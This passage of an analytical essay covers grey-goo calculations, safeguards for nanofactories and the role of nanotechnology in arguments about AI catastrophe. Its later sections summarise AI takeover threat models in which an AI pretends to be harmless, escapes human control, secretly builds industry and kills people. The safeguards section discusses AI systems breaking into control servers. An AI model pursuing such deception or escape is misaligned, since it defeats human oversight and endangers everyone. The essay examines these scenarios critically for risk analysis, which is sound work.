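Wear slows growth only slightly unless it is severe. If each machine breaks after making one copy, it only replaces itself, and the population never grows. If each makes two copies before it breaks, the population multiplies by about 1.6 in each cycle, and a thousandfold increase takes about 14 cycles. If each makes seven, which Feynman gives as the minimum for an Autofac, the same increase takes almost exactly ten cycles, as it would if the machines never broke.

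Copying errors could be damaging because they can accumulate over generations. In a steel workshop, each generation of tools might be slightly less accurate than the one before. Carl Feynman argues that toolmakers worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones between 1750 and 1840, and that an Autofac could apply the same methods in every generation. Atomic precision would largely avoid gradual drift, since an atom is either bonded in the right place or it isn't. Errors in the instructions are more serious. In von Neumann's scheme, a random change to the machine usually stops it from reproducing, but a change to the instruction tape passes to every descendant. Most such changes would harm the machine. Freitas and Merkle warn that very small replicators would go through generations so quickly that they could evolve if their designers carelessly allowed it. A factory that receives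 its instructions from outside doesn't inherit a tape, so it can't pass on mutations in this way.

### Freitas's calculation for grey goo

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) is the most detailed attempt to work out how these limits act together. It is about grey goo, a risk Drexler later ranked below deliberate misuse. Its machines are therefore autonomous replicators rather than factories, but much of the arithmetic applies to both.

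Freitas assumes that the replicators would consume living things, because these supply both carbon and fuel. Ordinary rock contains plenty of silicon and aluminium but far too little energy to run such machines. He estimates that the smallest useful replicator, with two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer, would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. Faster arms might in theory cut this to one second, but he thinks the extra heat and errors would probably rule that out.

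Life on Earth has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23 percent is carbon. A single replicator would have to multiply its mass by about 7 × 10³² to use all of that carbon. Freitas puts the time at 7,600 seconds, or about two hours, if each part starts work as soon as it is finished. If each copy starts work only when complete, it takes 109 doublings, or about three hours.

He then considers how the need to reach food would slow the replicators down. Carried by the wind at 10 metres a second, descendants of a single replicator would need about a month to cover the Earth. The time falls as the square root of the number of release points, so with 10,000 evenly spaced points it would be about six hours. Dispersal would therefore slow an accidental release from one laboratory much more than a planned attack from many points.

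Scarce elements are the next constraint. The published designs for diamond-like machine parts contain 4 to 8 percent sulphur, while the human body contains about 0.2 percent. A replicator built to those designs might take up to 41 times as long to make each copy because it would have to gather sulphur. Freitas expects better designs to need less of the rare elements. A machine able to digest every kind of living tissue would also be very complicated. He thinks the greatest near-term danger might be a simpler machine that consumes a single uniform material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads.

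### Speed against heat

Waste heat is the strictest limit in Freitas's paper. He assumes that a replicator gives off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram it builds, based on Drexler's estimate for chemistry not specially designed to save energy. That is about 25 times the heat per kilogram from the factory in *Nanosystems* and a fifth of that from Phoenix's factory.

The Earth radiates heat into space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Freitas models the planet as a nearly black ball with no atmosphere to trap heat, which sunlight alone would keep at 281 kelvin, or 8°C. For any higher temperature, the formula gives the extra heat the Earth could shed, and therefore how fast replicators could work without warming it further.

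Once the replicators reach that rate, they can add only a fixed mass per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. One of his examples allows the replicators to warm the Earth to 300 kelvin. Counting doublings, they would grow from one machine to 50 million tonnes in less than three hours, if the wind could spread them fast enough. That is a thousandth of 1 percent of the mass of living things. The remaining growth would take about seven months.

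Freitas calculated the minimum time for the last doubling at different temperatures and levels of efficiency:

| Temperature of the Earth | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4°C warmer) | 19 months | 8 weeks | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19°C warmer) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

According to the paper's abstract, replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to finish. That figure matches the first entry in the table, which covers only the last doubling. By Freitas's reasoning, the whole heat-limited stage takes twice as long, a little over three years.

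A second, larger problem with the figure works in the opposite direction. The times in the table imply that the last doubling gives off about 5 × 10²³ joules, which is 100 megajoules for every kilogram of life on Earth. But the replicators could turn less than a quarter of that mass into copies, and they would build only half of those copies in the last doubling. At 100 megajoules for each kilogram built, the last doubling would give off about 6 × 10²² joules and take about ten weeks, and the whole heat-limited stage would take about five months. Freitas also calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, so replicators that got their energy from it could not give off five times as much.

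Slower replicators would produce less heat, but plants would grow back behind them. Freitas estimated that the replicators would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter a year to outpace regrowth. He concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every scenario he examined in time for a defence. He recommended infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface and an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous foraging replicators.

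### Finney's objections

Within weeks, the programmer Hal Finney carefully criticized the paper in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), a message to an internet mailing list. He thanked Freitas for putting numbers into a debate that had mostly lacked them, but disputed the conclusions Freitas drew from them.

Finney thought the 20-month scenario made no sense, because replicators would need to go that slowly only to consume the biosphere unnoticed, and people would notice missing cities long before they noticed a change in the climate. This is a fair criticism of the 20-month figure. Replicators that did not need to stay hidden could heat the planet much more, and the table shows how much time that would save.

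Finney also rejected the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had estimated it for systems whose designers did not care about waste heat, but anyone designing replicators to escape detection would care a great deal. Plants already do better, at 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they take up. Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules, the seven months in Freitas's example would shrink to about three weeks. If the heat is counted only for the mass built, they shrink to less than three days.

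Freitas had partly anticipated this, arguing that early designs would waste energy and that a machine able to consume anything would need especially complicated chemistry. Both points are plausible, but neither establishes how much energy is needed per kilogram. The time available for a response is directly proportional to that figure, and published estimates range from 0.1 megajoules, Drexler's theoretical minimum, to 500 megajoules, implied by Phoenix's design. The calculation shows convincingly that heat would slow the final stage, but the range is too wide to determine whether the warning would last days or years.

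Finally, Finney complained that the paper treats detection as the hard part and defence as comparatively easy. One proposed defence would use about 10²¹ tiny robots to search inside every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth for intruders about once a year. Finney saw a mismatch between defenders this advanced and attackers less efficient than grass. He expected that replicators could destroy the world many times over before anyone finished building such a system.

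### Replicators in the sea, on rock and in the air

Freitas also considered replicators that could grow elsewhere before attacking living things. "Grey plankton" would live on the sea floor, where deposits of frozen methane contain about ten times as much carbon as all living things. He calculated that their heat would become measurable once they totalled about 20,000 tonnes worldwide. "Grey lichen" would build itself from the silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen in rocks and run on sunlight. Even if it covered all the land, it would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of the biosphere. In a deliberate attack, replicators might multiply unnoticed and then switch from copying themselves to causing destruction, which would leave less time to respond than a slow conversion of the whole biosphere.

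"Grey dust" is the fastest of these. It would float in the air, run on sunlight, and build itself from carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen. Ultraviolet light would destroy very small machines, so Freitas gives each one a graphite shield, which brings its radius to 275 nanometres. Each machine would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, the dust would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it three and a half hours later, at two days. These times again assume that each part starts work immediately. By the doubling count, the dust would need about 2.9 days, with five hours between the two levels. Growth would then slow sharply because the machines would be shading one another.

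His proposed remedy is a net with holes smaller than the dust. Aircraft or rockets would release 88 kilograms of non-replicating robots from each of a million sites. The robots would spread the net around the planet and sweep the atmosphere in about a day. In a second message, Finney (2000) called the dust "an amazingly virulent threat" and did not find the net promising, since a single missed machine could start the process again.

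He thought chemistry was a more promising limit. The dust would have to consist of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, and Finney doubted that anyone could build a replicator from these four elements, because most of the larger designs also use others. Freitas agreed that it would be very difficult, though possible in theory. He lists the composition of three machine parts. A positioning device is 91 percent these four elements, but a pump and a gear are each more than half silicon. Air contains less than one part in a billion of silicon or sulphur. All known organisms also need phosphorus and sulphur. This doesn't prove that such a machine is impossible, but nobody has designed one.

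## Which dangers did nanotechnology writers rank highest, and what safeguards did they propose?

Early writers on molecular manufacturing worried most about an accident with a machine that copies itself. By 2004, Drexler and Phoenix thought the greater danger was deliberate misuse, above all the mass production of weapons. Most of the safeguards that they and others proposed still work best against accidents.

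### From accident to misuse

In 1986, the "Engines of Destruction" chapter of *Engines of Creation* described artificial "plants" that could crowd out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread on the wind and destroy the biosphere within days. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's conclusion that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". The chapter also dealt with weapons, but the risk of an accident made the stronger impression.

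Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to a much larger audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials, secret information and large facilities, but he feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would let a small group or even one person cause mass destruction. He wrote that grey goo might come from "a simple laboratory accident", and that an attacker might design a device to harm only one region or one genetically distinct group.

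Joy's point about small groups applies to the use of an existing nanofactory, whose owner would need little more than power, feedstock and a design file, but not to the long and expensive research needed to develop one. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within 20 years, mainly because a physicist had told him that electronic circuits made of single molecules were now practical. But such circuits are not a manufacturing method, and no assembler had been built by the end of 2020.

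Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which were hard to develop but would be easy for others to copy. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of the dangers but rejected this remedy. He argued that a government could not cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because many industries were making their products smaller for different reasons. He thought a ban on the whole field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He preferred a "fine-grained" version, in which researchers would give up only machines that could copy themselves in nature.

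Freitas and Merkle added that a ban would mostly stop law-abiding groups, which are the most likely to develop defences. They quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who pointed out that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later bombarded London. The example is weak because nearly 70 years separate the two events. The general argument is better, but it assumes that defences can keep up with attacks. If they can't, research by responsible groups only makes the danger arrive sooner. Joy doubted that defences could keep up, although by late 2003 he too was saying that the "good guys" needed a head start.

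### Why a factory would not run away

Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, argued that fast production does not require machines capable of runaway replication. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, listed what a runaway replicator, or "grey goo", would need, and Freitas and Merkle reproduce the list. It would have to move through the environment inside a shell that kept out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, and carry its own complete blueprints and computers to read them. It would also have to break down whatever it found into simple feedstock and build working machinery from that.

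A nanofactory needs only the last of these abilities, because people can move it, feed it and send it instructions. Every extra ability would add parts that the factory had to make each time it copied itself, which would slow it down. Manufacturers would therefore have good commercial reasons to leave out the other abilities, even if they cared nothing for safety.

A factory could turn into grey goo by accident only if its engineers unintentionally added several complicated systems. In *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), an announcement of the paper, Phoenix said runaway replication could come only from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process". The early machines would not pose this danger either, because they would be tools that could not work by themselves. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology claims there is "absolutely no risk" of accidental grey goo at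 any stage. That claim is convincing for sealed factories, but it would not hold for a project that began with living cells, which already feed and multiply.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) agrees that an accident is extremely unlikely, and suggests checking whether a design is a replicator before a factory builds it. Its conclusion that grey goo is improbable overall doesn't follow, because someone might build it on purpose. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* also points out that safeguards against accidental replicators don't rule out deliberate ones. According to Open Philanthropy, Phoenix himself has argued that somebody will probably try to make grey goo eventually. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thinks grey goo would be nearly useless to armies and businesses, but might appeal to blackmailers and to the kind of hobbyist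 who releases computer viruses.

Phoenix and Drexler ranked weapons as a greater danger than runaway replicators because weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. A government could use nanofactories to make powerful, non-replicating weapons in greater numbers than any country has ever had. Phoenix wanted policy research to treat deliberate abuse as the main concern and runaway replication as a more distant one.

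### An arms race measured in doublings

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had already worked out how such an arms race might go. He thought a self-copying weapon that killed people with certain genes would be of little military use, because it would endanger its makers and do nothing to an enemy whose weapons ran without people. He was more worried about self-copying factories used for ordinary military production.

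He expected the race to begin once such factories seemed about five years away. Several countries would join, and even the leader would probably be only a few years ahead. He therefore thought a confrontation between rough equals was more likely than domination by one country.

Suppose two countries have equal stocks of factories with the same doubling time T, and one starts to multiply them a time d before the other. While both stocks are growing exponentially, the first country's advantage is

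advantage = 2^(d/T)

Gubrud thought the doubling time might be as short as 15 minutes, in which case a side that started an hour late would be at a disadvantage of 16 to 1. If the factories take 12 hours to double, as Phoenix's might, a day's delay gives a disadvantage of 4 to 1. With the five-week doubling time of Carl Feynman's machine shop, a day's delay would put the late side only 2 percent behind. Gubrud thought an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike, so factories much slower than the ones he imagined could still be destabilising.

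The advantage would not last, however. Each country's growth would slow when it ran short of materials or energy, and a rival with equal resources would reach the same limit a little later. A leader that saw a rival catching up might therefore feel pressure to attack while it was still ahead. A country that knew it was weaker would have a reason to begin its buildup in secret.

Gubrud thought a build-up might reach its limits within a day, but limited energy could slow it sooner than he allowed for. A one-gigawatt power station could power the production of about 900 tonnes an hour at the energy use implied by *Nanosystems*, but only about 7 tonnes an hour at Phoenix's figure. Once power limits production, output is steady and a late start matters much less. After 30 days of steady production, a country that started one day late would be only about 3 percent behind. The pressure to move first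 would therefore be greatest before either country ran short of power.

Gubrud also distinguished between an arms race and a crisis in which each side has to decide whether to attack. During the Cold War, submarines helped prevent a first strike because an enemy could not find them all. He argued that vast numbers of tiny sensors would make anything that large impossible to hide. The two sides' small weapons would mingle at sea and in orbit, and as their numbers rose, each weapon would be closer to an enemy weapon. A coordinated surprise attack could then destroy many of the other side's weapons before the rest were warned.

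Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons might not deter an attack by a country with enough nanofactories. That country could dig deep shelters for its whole population, build swarms of missile interceptors, and perhaps send insect-sized machines to disable an enemy's warheads. Even the shelters would alarm its rivals, because they would look like preparation for war. But Gubrud also pointed out that radiation would damage nanomachines, and that a threatened country could use its own factories to build hundreds of thousands of warheads or more, which he conceded ought to be a sufficient deterrent. His conclusion that deterrence "will become obsolete" is therefore too strong, though he makes a good case that it would become less reliable.

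He wrote that AI systems that could replace people throughout industry and the armed forces would create the same problem even without nanotechnology, although conventional factories would multiply more slowly.

### The 2008 Oxford survey

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported what the participants in a conference on such risks thought of these dangers. At the meeting, held in Oxford in July 2008, participants gave their best guesses at the chances of various disasters before 2100. These were the median answers for molecular nanotechnology weapons and for superintelligent AI:

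| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk* gives more of the extinction estimates, including 1 percent for nuclear war and 0.5 percent for a nanotechnology accident. The participants thus thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as such an accident to end humanity, which agrees with Phoenix and Drexler's ranking.

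The agreement only weakly supports the ranking. The respondents were mostly academics who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and the survey did not select them for their knowledge of chemistry or weapons. Some may have taken their views from the same small group of writers. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008), which appeared that same year in a book Bostrom co-edited, traced the new dangers mainly to the availability and misuse of molecular manufacturing. The survey report advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and warned that they probably reflected many cognitive biases.

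### Safeguards built into the machine

The proposed safeguards have to deal with machines that could malfunction, careless owners who could make something harmful, and hostile states or AI systems that could use factories to prepare an attack. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each safeguard would work.

| Safeguard | Accident | Careless user | Hostile state | Hostile AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
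| Instructions broadcast from outside | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Dependence on supplied parts | Yes | Partly | No | Only if it can't make the parts |
| Foresight guidelines | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Central administration | Yes | Yes | No | Only while the controls hold |
| Monitoring and active defences | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Treaty ban | Partly | Partly | Only with good inspection | No |

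Merkle's "broadcast architecture" keeps the instructions outside the machines that do the building, as Phoenix's factory does. A machine that loses the signal stops, and copying errors can't build up in it because it carries no blueprint. Kurzweil points out that living cells lack this protection because they carry their own DNA. He proposes requiring machines to get their codes from a secure server, which could also stop a careless user from making unwanted copies.

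This does not protect against anyone who controls a transmitter. A hostile state could set up its own server, and an AI system might break into an existing one. The design file for a factory like Phoenix's would fit on a portable drive, and a thief with the file and a factory could run the factory from another computer unless its designers had locked it to the official server.

A machine can also depend on parts or chemicals that do not exist in nature. Freitas and Merkle describe a Zyvex design in which one tiny robotic arm builds another on a facing surface. The two arms then build two more, and the number keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. Power and commands come from outside, and each arm is assembled from ready-made parts that must lie in exactly the right places, so an arm that escaped would have nothing to build with.

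A supplier of such parts could refuse suspicious orders and limit how fast a customer's stock of factories grew. But a versatile nanofactory might be able to make the missing part itself, and a determined owner could try to redesign the factory to work without it. The safeguard would therefore work better with early factories that could make few things than with the versatile ones that the argument for catastrophe assumes.

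### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing combined these ideas with rules for developers in 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, compare them with the rules for recombinant DNA research, which biologists had adopted to regulate themselves. The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under the guidelines, developers should also discourage evolution in replicating systems, keep records of what those systems do, and consider giving devices a date on which they stop working.

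Under one rule, the designer of a machine that carries its own blueprint should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. The copy would then fail instead of becoming a slightly different machine that still works. This is a good defence against accidental evolution, but it doesn't stop a designer who wants to build a dangerous machine.

To encourage compliance, the guidelines propose cheaper insurance for companies that follow them and legal liability for misuse. They also recommend reducing access to patents, technology and markets, where possible, for governments, companies and individuals that refuse to comply. Zyvex, where Freitas and Merkle both worked, was the first company to support the guidelines. Its chief executive wanted funding agencies to require grant recipients to pledge compliance.

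These measures could influence a business that needs customers and insurance. They would have little effect on a state with its own factories or on an AI system working in secret without grant funding.

The guidelines nearly influenced American law. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of standards for safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law called only for the study of molecular self-assembly that led to *A Matter of Size*, and the guidelines remained voluntary.

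### Central control of what factories make

Phoenix and Mike Treder, his colleague at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, also proposed a central authority that would decide what the factories could make. Restricted design software would let users invent new products without giving those products dangerous abilities. Drexler suggested a related safeguard to Open Philanthropy, in which the factory itself would be capable of making only a limited range of products, excluding weapons.

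This would be the best protection against careless users and small groups, because they would get the benefits of a factory without full control of it. The authority would still have to decide which products were dangerous. A runaway replicator needs an unusual combination of abilities, so an inspector might recognise its design fairly easily. A drone would be harder to judge, since the same motors and navigation computer could deliver either medicine or a bomb.

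The controls would also have to hold on every factory. If one owner removed the restrictions and the factory could then copy itself, it could make unrestricted copies. With a doubling time of 12 hours, there could be about a thousand after five days. Designers could reduce this risk by making ordinary factories unable to build other factories, but somebody would still need machines that could build them.

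A central authority also has to exist before rival factories do. If Gubrud is right that several countries would develop the technology at about the same time, each would have a strong reason to keep factories outside the system. The authority would also hold great power, and an AI system that took control of it might control every factory the authority ran.

### Monitoring and active defences

Some writers also proposed defences against people who ignore these restrictions. *Engines of Creation* proposed an "active shield", a system of nanomachines that would protect the biosphere as an immune system protects a body. Freitas later proposed surveillance and defensive robots against the forms of grey goo he had studied. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* argues that such an immune system must be in place before grey goo becomes possible and must be able to find replicators that multiply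 stealthily at very low concentrations.

Joy objected that a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as the immune system attacks the body in an autoimmune disease. He later called the idea "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone using it. Freitas and Merkle are more optimistic and compare defence against nanotechnology accidents with firefighting, which matches the response to the size of the fire, from a kitchen extinguisher to fleets of aircraft. Kurzweil compares such defence with protection against computer viruses. He estimated that the harm from viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks.

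Both comparisons overlook that fire services and antivirus companies learned from many incidents, most of them small, whereas the first serious outbreak of replicators might be the only one. Kurzweil admitted that computer viruses are less deadly than replicators, but expected people to respond much more vigorously to a deadly threat. That would help only if they responded before the outbreak had spread too far.

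A worldwide shield would also need the consent of the countries in which it operated. Gubrud warned that if a country discovered tiny foreign machines on its territory, that might be its last warning before a disarming attack. The country could not easily tell a defensive network from an invasion, and whoever controlled the network might be able to use it for either purpose.

### Treaties and inspection

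Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, argued that the law should treat nanotechnology as it treats explosives. Anyone can buy a highway flare, but treaties restrict nuclear weapons to a few countries. He argued that governments should likewise ban the most dangerous systems and allow safer ones under suitable supervision. He contrasted this with calls to block the research altogether, citing as an example Sean Howard's 2002 article proposing an "inner space treaty".

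A ban on autonomous replicators should be fairly easy to negotiate, since industry has no use for them. But Phoenix and Drexler ranked them as a lesser danger than weapons made in nanofactories. A ban on those weapons would matter more, though it would be much harder to enforce because the same machine could make both weapons and computers.

Joy recognised that a ban on nanotechnology would be hard to verify. Inspectors can verify a ban most easily when forbidden work looks different from permitted work, and he noted that radioactivity had made nuclear tests easy to detect. For nanotechnology, he wanted inspectors to examine computer data as well as buildings, and scientists to report violations even at great personal risk. The biological weapons treaty he took as a model is a discouraging precedent, because it has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons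 programme after signing it.

Gubrud suggested limiting the number of weapons, because a huge arsenal is easier to see than a single workshop. Countries would promise not to mass-produce arms or prepare the facilities to do so, and would let their treaty partners monitor their territory. Fast factories would weaken this arrangement, since a country could obey the limits until a crisis and then build an arsenal within days. Gubrud expected weak controls to collapse once countries began to threaten one another, and thought that only a shared international security system could last.

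Such a system would still be an agreement among governments. It could restrict an AI's access to factories that governments knew about, but inspectors would first have to find any that the AI had built in secret.

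## What part do nanofactories play in arguments about AI catastrophe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who in 2000 led the founding of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did the most to connect nanofactories with AI. At first he feared nanotechnology more than AI. According to the forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, he forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnology disaster would come between 2003 and 2015, and put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology at 70 percent or more. He proposed building a friendly AI as fast as possible to prevent this. By 2008 he saw an unfriendly AI as the main danger, and nanotechnology as its quickest way of acting on the physical world.

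### Four versions of the scenario

Yudkowsky (2008) set out the new argument in a chapter of the same book that contains Phoenix and Treder's. In his scenario, an AI that starts with only an internet connection learns to design proteins that fold into useful shapes. It orders them from commercial laboratories and gets someone who doesn't know their purpose to combine them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which helps to build better ones until the AI has molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about a week from the moment the AI could solve the protein problem. He admitted that this was only a route he had thought of, but if the AI thought a million times faster than a person, it would have about 19,000 years of thinking time in that week to find a better one.

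Yudkowsky called the AI's goal "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world on a large scale in a short time. Nanotechnology suits this goal because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of precise parts. An AI with its own factories could work at its own speed instead of waiting for human workers. Yudkowsky thought it would then not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

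He also had a reason for assuming such power that does not depend on a forecast. He called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption", because an AI that would hurt people if it could do anything is badly designed. Similarly, an engineer can build a bridge to withstand a once-in-a-thousand-years flood without predicting one. This assumption requires only that nanofactories might be possible, while a forecast of how an AI will kill people needs much more evidence.

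*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists four phases in his account of an AI takeover. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and becomes far more capable. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to be harmless and escaping human control if necessary. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing everyone to remove opposition. In one of Bostrom's examples of this last phase, the AI has already spread a small number of replicating machines thinly around the world. At a set time, nanofactories appear everywhere at once and produce poison gas or insect-sized robots that hunt people. Bostrom added that a superintelligence could probably think of something more effective.

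The best-known version is in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). It begins with ordered proteins, as in 2008, but the first nanofactory then builds "diamondoid bacteria", machines named for their stiff material and their ability to copy themselves. They get energy from sunlight and material from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They spread around the planet on high winds, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. They closely resemble the "grey dust" that Freitas analysed in 2000, so Finney's doubt about building a replicator from those four elements applies to them too.

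Bostrom's scattered seeds and Yudkowsky's bacteria are autonomous replicators, unlike Drexler's sealed factories. The reassurance about accidents does not apply to them because the AI would make them on purpose, but making them would be harder than building a factory.

*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology as a measure of an AI's ability. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to design a nanosystem is dangerous enough that its developers must get its goals right on the first try. They could not realistically train it on a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, so it would have to apply what it had learned from easier problems. Yudkowsky doubts that good behaviour learned on those problems would carry over as reliably as technical skill.

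He also argues that whoever builds a safe AI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is nanomachines that destroy the world's AI chips, which he offers to indicate how much power this would take, not as a plan. If nanofactories are impossible, the developers of a safe AI will also need another way to stop their rivals.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the president of his institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's fictional example, an AI called Sable uses an engineered disease to weaken humanity. The book's case depends less on any one weapon than on the general power of intelligence. The first part of its online supplement, *Humanity's Special Power*, is also about intelligence and refers readers to the book's opening chapter on what intelligence is, whether machines can surpass people and whether it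 has a practical limit.

### Attack, industry and surprise

In AI catastrophe scenarios, nanofactories give the AI a means of attack, an industrial base that needs no human workers, and enough speed and surprise to prevent a response.

The diamondoid bacteria are mainly a means of attack. An attack meant to cause extinction has to reach nearly everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines, but it might need only one kind of weapon.

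Yudkowsky put more weight on industry in spoken remarks that Mayer quotes in an online comment. He imagined a civilisation of a billion geniuses, each thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person, with no access to the world except the internet. Plenty of people would help them, but human hands would be "glacially slow". So they would get people to build nanofactories, and then would no longer need the people. He added that they would not have to advertise this while it was happening.

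In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, a writer on global risks, explains why an AI would need an industrial base. An AI needs a constant supply of electricity, whereas people can live without it. If the AI killed everyone and had no robots to run the power stations, it would soon stop working. If it left survivors, they could attack the few data centres it depended on. Turchin adds that nanotechnology could supply much better computers, which would keep the AI ahead of any rivals.

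In these arguments, nanofactories also let an AI build its industry before people can stop it. Turchin expects people to notice an ordinary robotic industry and attack it before it is finished. He thinks nanotechnology would avoid this because the first replicators would take only weeks to obtain and days to copy themselves. In his account, the AI's safety depends on nobody noticing the build-up, which speed alone doesn't guarantee.

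The three jobs make different demands on a nanofactory. If only a short list of reactions works reliably, a factory might still produce some weapon, but it could not make the chips, motors and power equipment that an independent industry needs. A versatile factory that took a month to double could supply that industry but would be too slow to take anyone by surprise. A disappointing result in chemistry could therefore rule out one job without ruling out the others.

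The industry can also be small on the day of the attack, as long as it can keep the AI running and grow. An AI with no surviving opponents that started with a thousandth of the world's present industry and doubled it every year would match today's output in ten years, provided that it could make or store enough spare parts. The AI would need rapid growth far more before an attack, when people could still interfere, than afterwards.

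### The nanofactory as a lower bound

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls the nanotechnology scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a superintelligence would kill people. He thinks the machines described in Drexler's *Nanosystems* are clearly possible, so an AI more capable than Drexler could do at least that much, and perhaps something nobody has imagined. He does not claim to know which method it would use. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a champion can predict who will win without being able to predict the champion's moves.

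This reasoning combines two claims. The first is that nanofactories would give a superintelligence at least one workable route to power, and chemists and engineers can test much of this claim. The second, more general claim is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some route even if this one failed. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states Bostrom's premise in general terms, as the claim that a superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to bring any resource on Earth under its control. The premise names no technology, so no experiment on mechanosynthesis could refute it.

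The argument becomes hard to test when someone uses nanofactories to defend the general claim, then says it doesn't matter if nanofactories can't work. If they can't, the lower bound on what an AI could do drops to whatever the next-best known method could achieve.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanofactories have a 30 percent chance of giving an AI a workable route, and that three other methods each have a 10 percent chance if all the earlier ones have failed. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9³, or about 49 percent. Without nanofactories it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, so on these numbers, proof that nanofactories are impossible should nearly halve a person's confidence that an AI would have a workable route. Anyone whose confidence would not change at all must have other grounds for it and should state them.

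The AI developer Ben Goertzel, who himself expects superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, made a related complaint about Bostrom's book. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) argued that Bostrom hedges his claims so carefully that nobody could prove them wrong, while writing in a tone that suggests disaster is likely. Goertzel accepts that disaster is possible, but thinks people too often present arguments that it is possible as if they showed it is likely.

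Goertzel suggests experiments on less capable AI systems to find out when a "treacherous turn" occurs. This is Bostrom's term for an AI cooperating while it is weak and striking without warning once it is strong. The experiments would test whether an AI might want to prepare an attack in secret, which matters whatever technology it would use.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputes the premise that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing a human to a human facing a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse. The chess example has a similar weakness, because a champion wins from an equal position but can't win with only a king. An AI that starts with computers and an internet connection may or may not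 have a winning position, and its intelligence alone doesn't determine which.

Part of the claim has already been tested. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve the protein-folding problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then learned to predict the shapes of most proteins very accurately, so the critics were wrong. But predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a set of proteins that will build a factory.

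*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the 2023 review of research on mechanosynthesis, took the lower-bound scenario literally and checked it against laboratory results. That review and CBN's later experiments are both evidence on whether this particular bound holds, and they are a better way to settle the question than arguing about what a superior mind might think of.

### Weapons without nanofactories

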